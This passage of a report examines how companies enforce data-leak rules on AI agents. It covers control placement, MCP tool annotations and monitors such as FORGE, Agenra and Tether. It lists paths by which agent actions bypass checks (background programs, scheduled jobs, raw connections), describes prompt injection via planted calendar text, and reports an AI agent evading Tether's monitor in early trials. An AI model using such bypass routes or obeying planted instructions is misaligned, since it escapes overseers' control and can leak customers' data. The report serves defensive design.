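| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server; request to a tool server other than a tool call (2 paths) | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
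| Handing work to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Effect that the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| **Paths certain to be checked, out of 15** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **13** |

The email tool is fairly easy to cover. A plain gateway catches the email if the tool server is remote, and the harness catches it in either case. The shell is harder because it appears in four rows. The harness checks the command when it starts, but can't block it from then opening a connection, continuing in the background or scheduling a job.

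Five paths bypass every design except a check in the kernel: programs left running, jobs handed to a scheduler, direct operations by the harness, local go-betweens and requests from a tool server. This seems too strict for direct operations. Toyoda and colleagues give the example of Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files, but Claude Code applies its permission rules before these tools run. The harness therefore checks the request, but not the file operation that follows. Checking the request may well be enough for a rule about which files an agent may open.

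### What the runs measured

To test the table, Toyoda and colleagues set up each design with real software, including Microsoft's toolkit as a gateway. They ran the same 15 actions on each design (these don't correspond to the 15 paths). A program replayed the actions without a language model, so that every run was the same. Before each run could begin, the control had to refuse one action that its policy prohibited, to confirm that it was working and not just switched on.

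A separate eBPF sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues compared this record with the control's own log, so that they didn't credit a control merely for reporting a decision. If the control reported a denial, they checked the kernel record for signs that the action had happened anyway.

The results matched the table for the actions tested. The plain gateway checked only calls to remote tool servers. Blocking direct network access also stopped the two actions that tried to connect directly. The permission chain and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and connecting directly to the network.

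The tested actions covered only four of the 15 paths: calls to remote tool servers, calls to local ones, direct operations by the harness and direct network connections. Toyoda and colleagues assessed the other 11 paths in their table, including the shell, by analysis alone. Some of the tested actions started programs, and these bypassed the harness's checks. Apparently the harness started those programs itself, without calling a shell tool, so the runs did not test how reliably a harness checks shell commands.

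An action also counts as "checked" even if the control made the wrong decision about it. A gateway that approved every email would get the same mark for coverage as one that enforced the company's rule perfectly. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test whether policies were good or whether an attacker could defeat them.

### Why a second check may add nothing

Adding a gateway doesn't extend coverage beyond the five paths the permission chain already checks, because the gateway receives calls to remote tool servers, which the harness has already checked. The gateway can read request details the harness didn't have, such as headers, and it gives the company a second chance to stop the email if the first check fails. But a background program started from the shell bypasses both, so installing more checks of these kinds makes no difference.

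Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining designs below the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is true of the five paths that bypass all of those designs, but less so of combinations in general, because a network block can stop a connection that the permission chain misses. According to their analysis, a gateway can also check some calls that one tool makes to another server, if the company routes them through it. A second control helps only if it covers a path that the first one doesn't, so adding a second control to the email tool does not restrict the shell.

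The harness and the kernel make a better pair, because the harness checks the only path the kernel is certain to miss, a tool that works entirely in the harness's memory. The harness also has the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation, while the kernel has file names, addresses and the history of each process. Connecting the two records takes work, since kernel events don't identify the tool calls behind them and some come from programs unrelated to the agent.

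Most available products are on the less complete side of this trade-off. Gateways were the largest group among the systems Toyoda and colleagues classified, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control they found suitable for their test.

### ActPlane in practice

A control in the kernel could check 13 of the 15 paths if it watched every relevant operation. When Toyoda and colleagues ran ActPlane on their 15 actions, it checked seven, allowing six and denying one. It missed the other eight, which were the seven tool calls and one direct network message.

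The kernel took part in all of these actions, but ActPlane checks an operation only where its developers have attached a hook, and the tool calls triggered none of them. The network message used UDP, which sends data without first setting up a connection, and ActPlane's documentation listed this as a gap. More hooks could raise the number, so the result applies to this version of ActPlane and doesn't set a limit on what a check in the kernel could catch. A company that relied on this version alone would miss calls to the email tool, which the harness or a suitably placed gateway can check.

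Zheng and colleagues had found a similar problem in their own test of 361 workplace tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these unsafe actions. Some of the remaining 28 were uploads or database changes inside another service, where ActPlane had no hook. The same problem arises with an email tool server that runs on another machine, because the kernel on the agent's machine may register a connection to the server, but the email is sent from the other machine.

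In Toyoda and colleagues' run, the only denial came when ActPlane killed a program as it started. ActPlane can also block an operation before it happens, which a veto requires, but on the test machine it ran in a mode that Zheng and colleagues use to watch operations and kill a process afterwards. Killing a process is enough if it hasn't done anything yet, but doesn't help if it has just sent a customer's order history. Getting ActPlane to run at all took some effort, because it failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel.

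The table leaves out one of the support agent's possible exits, the web search that runs on the model developer's servers, because all 15 paths start at the harness. The company can turn the search off, and Codex lets an administrator do this for all users.

With current tools, the company's best arrangement is probably a hook or gateway that holds unapproved emails, a shell without network access, and no hosted search. If the shell has to stay online, adding control in the kernel would help. This covers the most important ways customer records could leave, but the company has to express its single rule about those records in three forms, as a condition on the arguments of `send_email`, a list of addresses for the shell, and a setting for the search tool.

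## Why does a rule written for one tool not carry over to another?

Each tool the company adds can require another form of the rule. Suppose the support agent also gets a chat tool for talking to suppliers and a file-sharing tool for large documents. An order history can now leave the company through an email, a chat message, a shared link or a shell command. The company sees these as the same event, but a check in a harness or gateway usually starts from the tool's name. In the Model Context Protocol, each tool has an identifying name and its own schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts.

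A condition on `send_email` therefore doesn't run when the agent calls a chat tool such as `post_message`. Adding the second name to the condition doesn't help much, because the arguments differ. The email call contains an address, which a program can compare with the company's own domain. The chat call contains the name of a channel, and only the chat service has a record of whether an outsider belongs to it. The file-sharing call may contain just a file's ID and an access setting, so the order history isn't in the request. A shell command has no fixed place for the recipient or the content.

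The company could instead write a rule about effects that holds any action that would send a customer record outside the company without approval. That rule would cover all four routes and any tool the company adds later. But a program can apply it only if someone has stated, for each tool, whether it can send data out, which argument identifies the recipient, and where the content is.

### Rewriting the rule for every framework

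The same rule also changes from one framework to the next. A framework is a kit of ready-made code for building agents, and a large company may use several. When Microsoft introduced its Agent Control Specification (ACS), a format for policies that work across frameworks, it said customers had been patching together classifiers, validations and custom checks throughout their code, and that every team had built some version of this.

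Some teams put checks in the agent's own code. These worked reliably for simple conditions but were hard to audit or move to another framework. Other teams used the hooks that each framework provides. Hooks run at the right moments, but a team has to rewrite the same policy for each framework, and the security staff have no single place to read or change it. General policy engines such as Open Policy Agent evaluate structured data consistently, but they have no built-in model of an agent's work cycle, so a developer still has to decide when to call the engine, which facts to send and how to enforce the result. Microsoft described these problems while presenting its own remedy and gave no figures on how common they are, though the differences between hooks are easy to confirm from the frameworks' documentation.

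Engineers call this an M × N problem because connecting each of M frameworks to each of N controls takes M × N separate connections. A company with four frameworks and six controls would have to build 24. If every framework called its checks in the same way, each framework and each control would need only one adapter, or ten in total.

MCP has largely solved the M × N problem for tools. But in a conference talk, Degiorgio and Chan (2026), who build AI platforms at Bloomberg, argued that MCP lacks a standard way to apply controls between the model and the data. Companies therefore build their own proxies, and the same problem recurs for controls.

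ACS handles the differences between frameworks. In Microsoft's example, a policy forbids an email agent from writing to external recipients, and the same policy file produces the same verdict in a Python program and a Node program. But the policy reads the arguments of `send_email`, so a chat tool that takes a channel instead of an address would need another condition. A company with four frameworks and five tools that can send data might need 20 versions of the same rule. A common format for hooks would reduce that to five. Reducing it to one would also require a common description of what the tools do.

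### Four hints

In March 2025, MCP introduced tool annotations, a first step toward such a description. A server can attach a display title and four true-or-false hints to each tool. The table gives the hints' meanings and defaults from the Model Context Protocol (2025) schema, with the project's examples of how a harness might use them.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
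| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

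The second and third hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. Each hint defaults to its worst case, so a harness that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that can destroy data and contact strangers. The protocol's latest revision, from July 2026, did not change the hints, judging by the list in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

Products use the hints in different ways. According to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026), VS Code's Copilot asks the user before running any tool not marked read-only, ChatGPT's developer mode labels tools "READ" or "WRITE", and Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel to save time. Dumbris develops a proxy that relies on annotations, and so has an interest in their adoption.

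The hints are too coarse for the company's rule. An honest author would mark the record lookup as read-only, but there is no hint for marking the results as confidential. The closest hint to "can send data out" is `openWorldHint`, which, as Dumbris points out, covers both reading text from strangers and sending data to them. A tool that fetches a weather report and a tool that emails the accountant could both be open-world. "Outside" has no fixed meaning either, since it could mean beyond the company's network or beyond the machine where the server runs.

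For example, a web search tool changes nothing, so its author can truthfully mark it read-only. A harness that runs read-only tools without asking would then send a query even if it contained a customer's name. `readOnlyHint` only indicates whether a tool modifies anything, but the company is worried about disclosing customer information.

The hints also describe a tool as a whole, so `send_email` has the same hints whether the agent is writing to a colleague or to the accountant. Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a draft proposal, would let a harness obtain more specific annotations before a call, but the server would still supply them.

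Many servers don't provide hints. Even MCP's own example server, which developers consult to learn the protocol, had them on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project accepted olaservo's (2026) *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*. According to Dumbris, server authors skip the hints because most harnesses ignore them, and harness developers ignore them because most servers don't provide them.

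### What is an untrusted hint worth?

A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. When developers discussed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered how a harness could use it given that it couldn't be. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who according to Dumbris had written the proposal, argued that a harness should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

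According to the Model Context Protocol project, every annotation in its specification is a hint that a harness must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each harness then decides how much weight to give a hint, based on the information it has about the server. Under the schema, clients (the parts of a harness that communicate with servers) should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

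Hosmer's position is stronger than it may seem because each default is already the most cautious value, so a hint can only leave a tool's apparent risk unchanged or lower it. A harness that follows the defaults therefore loses no safety by ignoring hints from an untrusted server. Such hints can improve safety only in a harness that doesn't follow the defaults, where a hint that a tool is destructive might trigger a warning the user wouldn't otherwise get.

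In practice, few products distinguish between trusted and untrusted servers. According to the project, most treat any server that someone has installed as trusted. An employee who installs a convenient tool from the internet may therefore also be deciding, without knowing it, which of its actions need confirmation.

The project now judges proposals for new annotations by whether they are hints or contracts. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, its proposer is asking for a contract, and something has to enforce it, such as the authorization system, the transport or the program that runs the tool. The project recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

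By this test, the company's rule needs a contract. An "internal only" label on the agent's email tool records only what somebody intended if the mail server accepts any address. If the company configures the server to reject outside addresses, the label becomes true and a policy can rely on it.

### Risk depends on the rest of the session

Even an accurate label isn't enough to determine whether a tool is safe to use, because that depends on what else the agent can do and has already done. In June 2025 Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker may have written, and it can communicate with the outside. An attacker who plants instructions in that content may get the agent to fetch the private data and send it out.

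The MCP project describes how researchers combined a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. Reading a calendar is harmless in most sessions, but here it brought in an attacker's text, and the code tool let the attacker act on the machine. People often combine tools from several servers in one session, and no server's author can know which others will be in use.

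Microsoft gives a similar example with a credential for the chat service Slack. An agent can safely use it to post a meeting summary, but it becomes dangerous if the agent has read a confidential document or the chat group includes outsiders. A permission set in advance can't adjust to either condition.

The MCP project quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed labeling tools that read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out. The harness would never allow all three on one path. Once a session had taken in untrusted text, any action that could send data out would need a person's approval or would fail.

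The support agent, however, meets all three conditions on any ordinary request. A stranger writes to it, it looks up a record, and it replies by email. Banning the combination would stop the agent from doing its job. Requiring approval whenever all three were present would send nearly every reply to a manager, including notes about late parcels, and the manager would probably soon stop reading them. The three conditions are more useful for deciding which tools to withhold from an agent, such as a shell with network access.

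For the emails that remain, the check depends on whether this session has retrieved a record and whether this message contains it. MCP doesn't keep that history. Its July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, along with the header that identified them, so a gateway can't rely on MCP to identify which requests belong to the same task. A policy can use session state only if the harness or gateway keeps its own.

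### The proposals for new annotations

In March 2026 the MCP project listed five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Three of them, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, had not yet reached the draft stage. SEP-1984, a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces, was a draft, and so was SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity. (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal.)

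SEP-1913 comes closest to what the company needs. People at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after finding gaps while using MCP in their own products. Besides labeling tools, a server could label the data it returns, for instance as sensitive, private or possibly malicious, and record where the data came from. According to Dumbris, a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall, and the record of sources would grow as the agent read more. kapil8811's trial version in Python, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, also has categories for health, personal and financial data and for credentials, and lets a server declare where a tool's inputs and outputs go.

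With these labels, the customer database could mark an order history as private, and the harness could hold the email that follows without knowing anything about the database. But labels that only accumulate would also affect the note about a late parcel if the agent had looked up a record first. The label shows only that private data is in the session, so the company would need another check to find out whether the email contains it. The server also supplies the labels, so a careless server could return the same order history unmarked.

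Dumbris also describes community proposals for an `egressHint`, which would mark tools that can send data out. This would separate the two risks that `openWorldHint` combines. It would be the most useful single addition for the company's rule, because a harness could use it to find the email, chat and file-sharing tools without a list of names.

None of this is part of the standard yet. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, set up a group to examine the proposals together, when SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 were still listed as drafts. The group can recommend changes but can't make them. In late November, none of the five proposals appeared in the project's index of accepted and final proposals.

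Trust and sensitivity annotations are unlikely to be added to the protocol soon. The next release is due on March 30, 2027, according to the project's roadmap, updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and proposals have to be final by mid-January. Older proposals first need a sponsor and a place in the review queue. The annotations aren't among the roadmap's priorities, and proposals outside those priorities wait longer and need a stronger justification. The item called "primitive annotations" covers labels for the intended audience and priority of content, not trust or sensitivity.

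### Who should describe the tools?

A shared vocabulary of effects, such as "reads private data" and "sends data out", would let the company write its rule once. The company would have to trust the standards group to choose distinctions that matter for its rule, and `openWorldHint` makes one that doesn't quite fit. Either the tools' authors or the company that deploys them would also have to label each tool.

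A tool's author usually knows best what it does, and can describe it once for every customer. StackOne, which sells connections between agents and business software, has authors list the effects of each action, such as read, search, delete or execute, and derives MCP's hints from the list. An action is read-only if all its effects are reading or searching. But StackOne marks every action as open-world, because all of them contact an outside provider. This is accurate, but the hint then doesn't distinguish a lookup from a message to a stranger. Authors could also write more detailed mappings from a tool's arguments to the question a policy service must answer, as in the proposed COAZ mappings.

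A company that relies on tool authors' labels trusts every author to be honest and careful. It also relies on them for facts they can't know. An email tool's author doesn't know which domains belong to the company, or that the company treats order histories as confidential but not product manuals.

The company has those facts, and can write the mapping itself. In Microsoft's example, the company that deploys the email agent gives `send_email` the clearance "internal" in its own policy file. For the support agent, a fuller mapping might look like this:

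```yaml
find_customer: {sends_out: no,  returns: customer_record}
send_email:    {sends_out: yes, recipient: to,      content: body}
post_message:  {sends_out: yes, recipient: channel, content: text}
share_file:    {sends_out: yes, recipient: access,  content: file_id}
any_other:     {sends_out: yes, recipient: unknown, content: unknown}
```

The rule can now refer to "recipient" and "content" for every tool. The check still has to look up who is in a chat channel and open the file behind an ID, but the mapping gives it a starting point. The last line makes the check treat a newly installed tool as a possible leak until someone has examined it. That line also covers the shell, so the check would hold every shell command. To avoid this, the company should list the shell as unable to send once its network access is off.

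This approach relies mostly on the company's own staff, who have to read the documentation for every tool and keep the mapping up to date. The company still has to trust the tools' makers to some extent. If the maker of `find_customer` secretly copied each record to its own servers, the first line of the mapping would be false, and no check on the agent's calls would reveal it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes an extension to MCP for deciding which servers an agent may use, which of their tools it may call and how sensitive the data may be. Metere works for Enclawed, whose agent needed such a safeguard to use Google's servers for email and files. An attestation can establish who vouches for a server, but the company still has to decide whether to believe them.

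Most companies would probably do best to write their own mapping for the tools that can send data or return confidential records, using authors' labels as a first draft. A company that runs both the harness and the tool server can store its labels with the tools, in the `_meta` field that MCP reserves for custom information. Off-the-shelf harnesses would ignore these labels, but the company's own could enforce them.

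The mapping can also go out of date when a server's owner changes a tool. If the owner added a "copy to" argument to `send_email`, for example, a check that reads only `to` would miss the second recipient. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's description of its security group, the group's agenda includes whether such changes should count as ordinary new versions, grounds for a fresh approval or security incidents. Until there is a standard answer, the company can save the tool description it approved and have the gateway treat the tool as unlisted if that description changes. This would catch the new argument, but not a change in the server's behavior that leaves the description the same.

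## Which rules can a monitor apply, and how are they written?

With a mapping like this one, a check can recognize a record lookup or an outside message whatever the tool is called. The company still has to write its rule in a form that a program can evaluate before each action, and some sensible rules can't be written that way.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterizes exactly which policies a program can enforce by monitoring another program while it runs. The monitor is an abstract version of Anderson's reference monitor, and it can only end the run when the next action would break the policy.

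A run σ is a sequence of actions, possibly endless, and σ[..i] stands for its first i actions. A policy P is true of acceptable runs and false of all others. P is a safety property if every unacceptable run goes wrong at a definite step, after which no continuation τ can make it acceptable again:

```
If P(σ) is false, there is a step i such that
P(σ[..i] followed by τ) is false for every continuation τ.
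```

Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because a monitor can't look ahead. As *Science of Security Historical Perspective* summarizes the result, a monitor has to base a rejection on the beginning of the run alone.

"Never send a customer record outside the company without approval" is a safety property. The violation happens when the unapproved email goes out, and nothing the agent does later can undo it, so a monitor can enforce the rule by stopping the agent just before it sends that email. "Always notify the customer in the end" is a liveness property. It is never definitely broken at any step, because the agent might still send the notice later. Stopping the agent before it does so would guarantee that the notice never arrives.

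| Rule for the support agent | Enforceable by stopping? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a record outside without approval | Yes | The unapproved email is a definite step |
| Send at most one email per request | Yes | So is the second email |
| Look up a record only after the customer has confirmed their identity | Yes | The monitor can check the history at each lookup |
| Notify the customer in the end | No | The notice could still come |
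| Close a case only after notifying the customer | Yes | The monitor can block the closing |
| Answer every customer within a day | No | The monitor can't stop the clock |
| Reveal nothing about any record in an outside email | Only through a stricter rule | The rule compares different runs |

Schneider's condition alone would count deadlines as enforceable, because a missed deadline can be detected at a definite moment. But a monitor cannot stop time from passing, so Basin and colleagues (2012) separated the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

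The last rule in the table fails for another reason. An email can reveal a record without quoting it, for example by refusing a customer credit. Whether it does so depends on what the agent would have written if the record had been different, but a monitor can observe only the current run. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) acknowledges this limit for its own monitor. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule that limits where the agent can send data based on what it has read. This stricter rule is a safety property.

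Rewording a rule often helps. Blocking actions can't make an agent notify the customer, but it can keep the agent from closing the case before it does. All of this assumes that the monitor receives the relevant actions and can identify them, so a "yes" in the table means only that enforcement is possible in principle.

### Monitors that change actions

Agent guardrails usually refuse one tool call and let the session continue, which takes more than the power to end a run. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyzes monitors that can also suppress a single action or insert one of their own. Such monitors can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties.

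If the support agent tried to end a session without notifying the customer, such a monitor could send a standard notice itself. It could also enforce a rule that every approved release must have an entry in a disclosure log. The monitor would hold the email until the agent wrote the entry, then send it.

Inserting actions makes the monitor larger and riskier. To send a notice, it needs the right address, suitable wording and access to the email account, and a mistake in any of these has its own consequences. Suppressing actions can mislead the agent. If the monitor dropped an email but reported success, the agent would wrongly tell the customer that the accountant had the documents. For the company's rule, blocking is enough, provided the agent is told that the action was blocked.

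### The company's rule with two states

Schneider specified enforceable policies as automata, machines that move between states as actions occur. The company's rule needs two states, one for before a record lookup and one for after:

| State | Record lookup | Email inside the company | Approved outside email | Unapproved outside email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record read | Allow, and change state | Allow | Allow | Allow |
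| Record read | Allow | Allow | Allow | Block |

A check that judges each call on its own can't detect the earlier lookup, however carefully it reads the call. Suppose a customer types out a list of past purchases and asks the agent to forward it to an accountant. The agent does this without opening the database, so no company record leaves. In another session, the agent looks up the record and sends the same list to the same accountant. The two `send_email` calls are identical, so the check must either allow both and miss the violation, or block both, including the harmless email. An agent can phrase a record in countless ways, so a check that never missed one would have to block practically all outside email.

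Like labels that only accumulate, the automaton still blocks too much, including notes about late parcels. It can also miss a violation if a record reaches the agent by a route that doesn't change the automaton's state, such as a shell command that opens an exported customer list. And if the agent can save a file in one session and open it in the next, resetting the automaton to its first state each session erases history it needs to detect violations.

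### Following data with FORGE

A more detailed record of the session can reduce these errors. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built a monitor, now called FORGE, that keeps a graph of events (*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, 2026). Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, linked to the earlier events it may depend on. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the links backwards to find everything that could have influenced the action.

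The rules are in Datalog, a small logic language in which every evaluation is certain to finish. In simplified form, the company's rule might look like this:

```
HasRecord(x) :- ToolResult(x, "find_customer").
HasRecord(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasRecord(y).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasRecord(a), not Approved(a).
```

The first line marks the result of a record lookup. The second passes the mark to anything that depends on a marked event, directly or indirectly. The third denies an outside message that carries the mark and has no approval. A rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it.

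When the agent proposes an email, FORGE holds the call until the graph includes everything the email depends on. It then evaluates the rules using the graph, the call's arguments, and the verified identity of the user or agent. In tests on customer service tasks, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

The graph is more useful when the work is spread over several agents than when one agent does it all. FORGE can't determine which parts of its input a model used, so it treats each new message as dependent on the whole conversation. With a single agent, every email from that conversation after a lookup therefore carries the mark, just as in the two-state automaton. But if one agent handles records while another writes parcel notes from a separate feed, the second agent's emails stay unmarked, even though both work at the same time. A monitor with only a single log of all their actions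 would see a lookup followed by an email and couldn't rule out a connection.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a drug-safety system with several agents, which had to get approval before querying a US government database. The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials when the rule was only in the prompt, and none when FORGE enforced it. The final answers were correct in all 15 trials either way. However, an agent got approval by calling a registration tool, so the test shows that FORGE can enforce the order of steps, but not that anyone considered the request.

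They also used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks with long written policies. In an early test, they picked six airline and retail tasks to represent different kinds of violation, and ran three models five times on each. Agents with the policy in their prompt passed 52 of the 90 trials. Agents passed 88 when FORGE enforced the policy and the prompt left it out. A later test covered all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, and the prompt included the policy whether or not FORGE was enforcing it. FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. These smaller gains are a better guide to ordinary work, because most tasks are unlikely to lead the agent to break a rule.

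The drawback of cautious tracking was clearer in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while using tools. Adding FORGE to a prompt-based defense cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action never runs, as long as every action passes through it and the records of what happened are accurate. Code that opens a raw network connection, for example, bypasses FORGE.

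### Values with a known origin

A monitor can track data more precisely if the agent passes values along without rewriting them. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language in which each tool result gets a handle, a reference the agent can use in later calls. The monitor looks up the value stored behind the handle and checks where the value came from.

In their main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a confidential report once. A trusted function called Sanitize selects the public fields, and a company directory supplies Alice's address. When the agent proposes to send the result, the monitor checks that the body came from Sanitize, that the address matches the one the directory supplied, and that the agent has not used its one permitted send. It rejects the raw report, and it rejects a second attempt even if the first one failed.

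This could solve the late-parcel problem. The company could provide a function that takes a customer record and returns only a standard note with the delivery date. A rule could let the agent send that note without approval and require approval for everything else. This would help only if the agent sent the function's output unchanged. If the agent read the record and wrote its own message, the monitor would again have to treat the message as if it might contain anything in the record.

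Agenra can also require approval of one exact call. The approval works once and becomes invalid if the agent edits the text. This fits the company's rule well, because a manager who has approved sending an order history to the accountant hasn't approved sending a longer version or sending it to someone else.

The core of the monitor is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. The proofs don't cover the Python code that connects the core to the tools, or show that Sanitize removes confidential fields. They also can't make up for a condition that the rule's author forgot. In the report example, an agent could run an attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result to Alice, using up the only permitted send. Shivakumar and colleagues had to add a rule that Sanitize's input must be the report itself.

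Such rules are hard to change later because widening a permission can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete object B once and object A once, and the monitor checks the permissions in that order. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover both objects. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

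Agenra can check whether a rule change preserves every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this check on 51 changes they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved those sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. But a change can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two breaks no existing task but permits a second email.

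### What remains when the only tool is a shell

FORGE and Agenra both depend on tools with known functions. When an agent uses a shell, the monitor may have to run a command to find out what it does, which could cause the harm the monitor is supposed to prevent.

Tether, developed by Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It uses these records to infer simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload this file to that address". If the policy permits these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

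Tether's session state consists of labels on files and on the agent's context. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second, because the copy gave the report file the inventory's label. The report file would get the same label if the agent first copied the inventory through any number of temporary files.

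Tether has to work with much vaguer facts than a monitor for an email tool does. If a script reads the customer list and then writes a file of delivery dates, Tether labels the new file as confidential because it can't determine what the script copied. A search through all files on the machine counts as reading every one, including secret files whose contents the agent never used. Tether can't follow data through database queries or programs that keep running in the background, so it has to block them or leave them untracked. This seriously limits its use for a support agent, whose records are probably in a database. The current version also can't read encrypted web traffic to real sites, though it can still use the labels of the files a program read before connecting.

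Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, keeping only runs whose actions Tether can trace. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which a company might well want to know about. In another 17, a search had opened secret files. The researchers had refined their policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much, so a company starting with new rules should expect more false alarms.

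They also proved in Lean that the policy has general properties, such as never letting secret data into the agent's context. The proofs start from the actions Tether infers, so they hold only if those inferences are correct. Early versions sometimes inferred actions incorrectly. An AI agent told to get past the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts at first, and in none after two rounds of repairs.

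### Turning written policy into rules

Most managers can't write these rules themselves because they don't know Datalog or Lean. A specialist could, but would have to keep translating policies that may run to hundreds of lines and change often. Several projects therefore have a language model translate the written policy into rules once, before the agent starts work. A program then applies those rules to every call without consulting a model.

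Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* describes an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos that works this way. The user writes a "constitution" in plain English, and a model turns it into rules for each tool. Another component generates test cases to expose gaps and contradictions. A verifier compares the rules with the original text, and a judge keeps revising them. The finished rules allow a call, deny it or refer it to a person. Provos calls the project early research, and the article gives no measurements.

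IronCurtain evaluates each argument of a call separately and applies the most restrictive result. This could be awkward for the company's rule, which applies only when an email containing an order history is addressed to someone outside the company.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the errors that occur when a policy is translated into rules. They tested a compiler, also called NOMOS, that their employer, Corners, developed. The compiler has a model extract candidate rules from the policy, using only conditions from a list that a person has prepared. It repeats the extraction five times and keeps the rules that most attempts produced. Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work with the available tools.

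Of 79 candidate rules from an airline policy, 29 had a defect of this kind, as did 7 of 53 from a retail policy. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. Other rules required the customer's consent just to check a flight, or referred to an argument that the tool didn't have. After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. A larger model made some of the same mistakes.

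The code can't check whether a rule matches the meaning of the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules on past successful sessions. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A company with records of its support agent's work could run the same test with little effort.

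Replaying successful sessions reveals rules that block too much, but it doesn't reveal missing rules, because a missing rule blocks nothing. To find missing rules, someone has to check that each requirement in the policy has a rule that implements it. Palumbo and colleagues recommend this for FORGE, along with the reverse check that every rule has a basis in the policy text.

With the finished rules in place, the share of the agent's changes to bookings and orders that violated the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) in τ²-bench's airline tasks, and from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582) in its retail tasks. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. The starting figures drop to 36.8% and 13.6% if the policy is read as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several announced changes. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell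 under two requirements for which the compiler had produced no rule.

A model that translates a policy in advance is easier to supervise than one that judges every call. It never reads the stranger's email, and a person can review ten rules in an afternoon. But its mistakes end up in the rules and recur in every session until somebody notices them. If IronCurtain's verifier is also a language model, a person still needs to review the rules, because the verifier may misread the same sentence in the same way. For a rule as short as the company's, a person should probably write the final version and use a model only for a first draft.

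### Rules that need judgment

Some rules can't be translated into checks that a program can run. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer agrees to it. A program can detect the customer's "yes", but it can't reliably check whether the agent described the change properly, so Yu and colleagues left the listing requirement out of their handwritten rules. Rules such as "share only what the accountant needs" and "refuse if the customer seems to be under pressure" are even harder to check.

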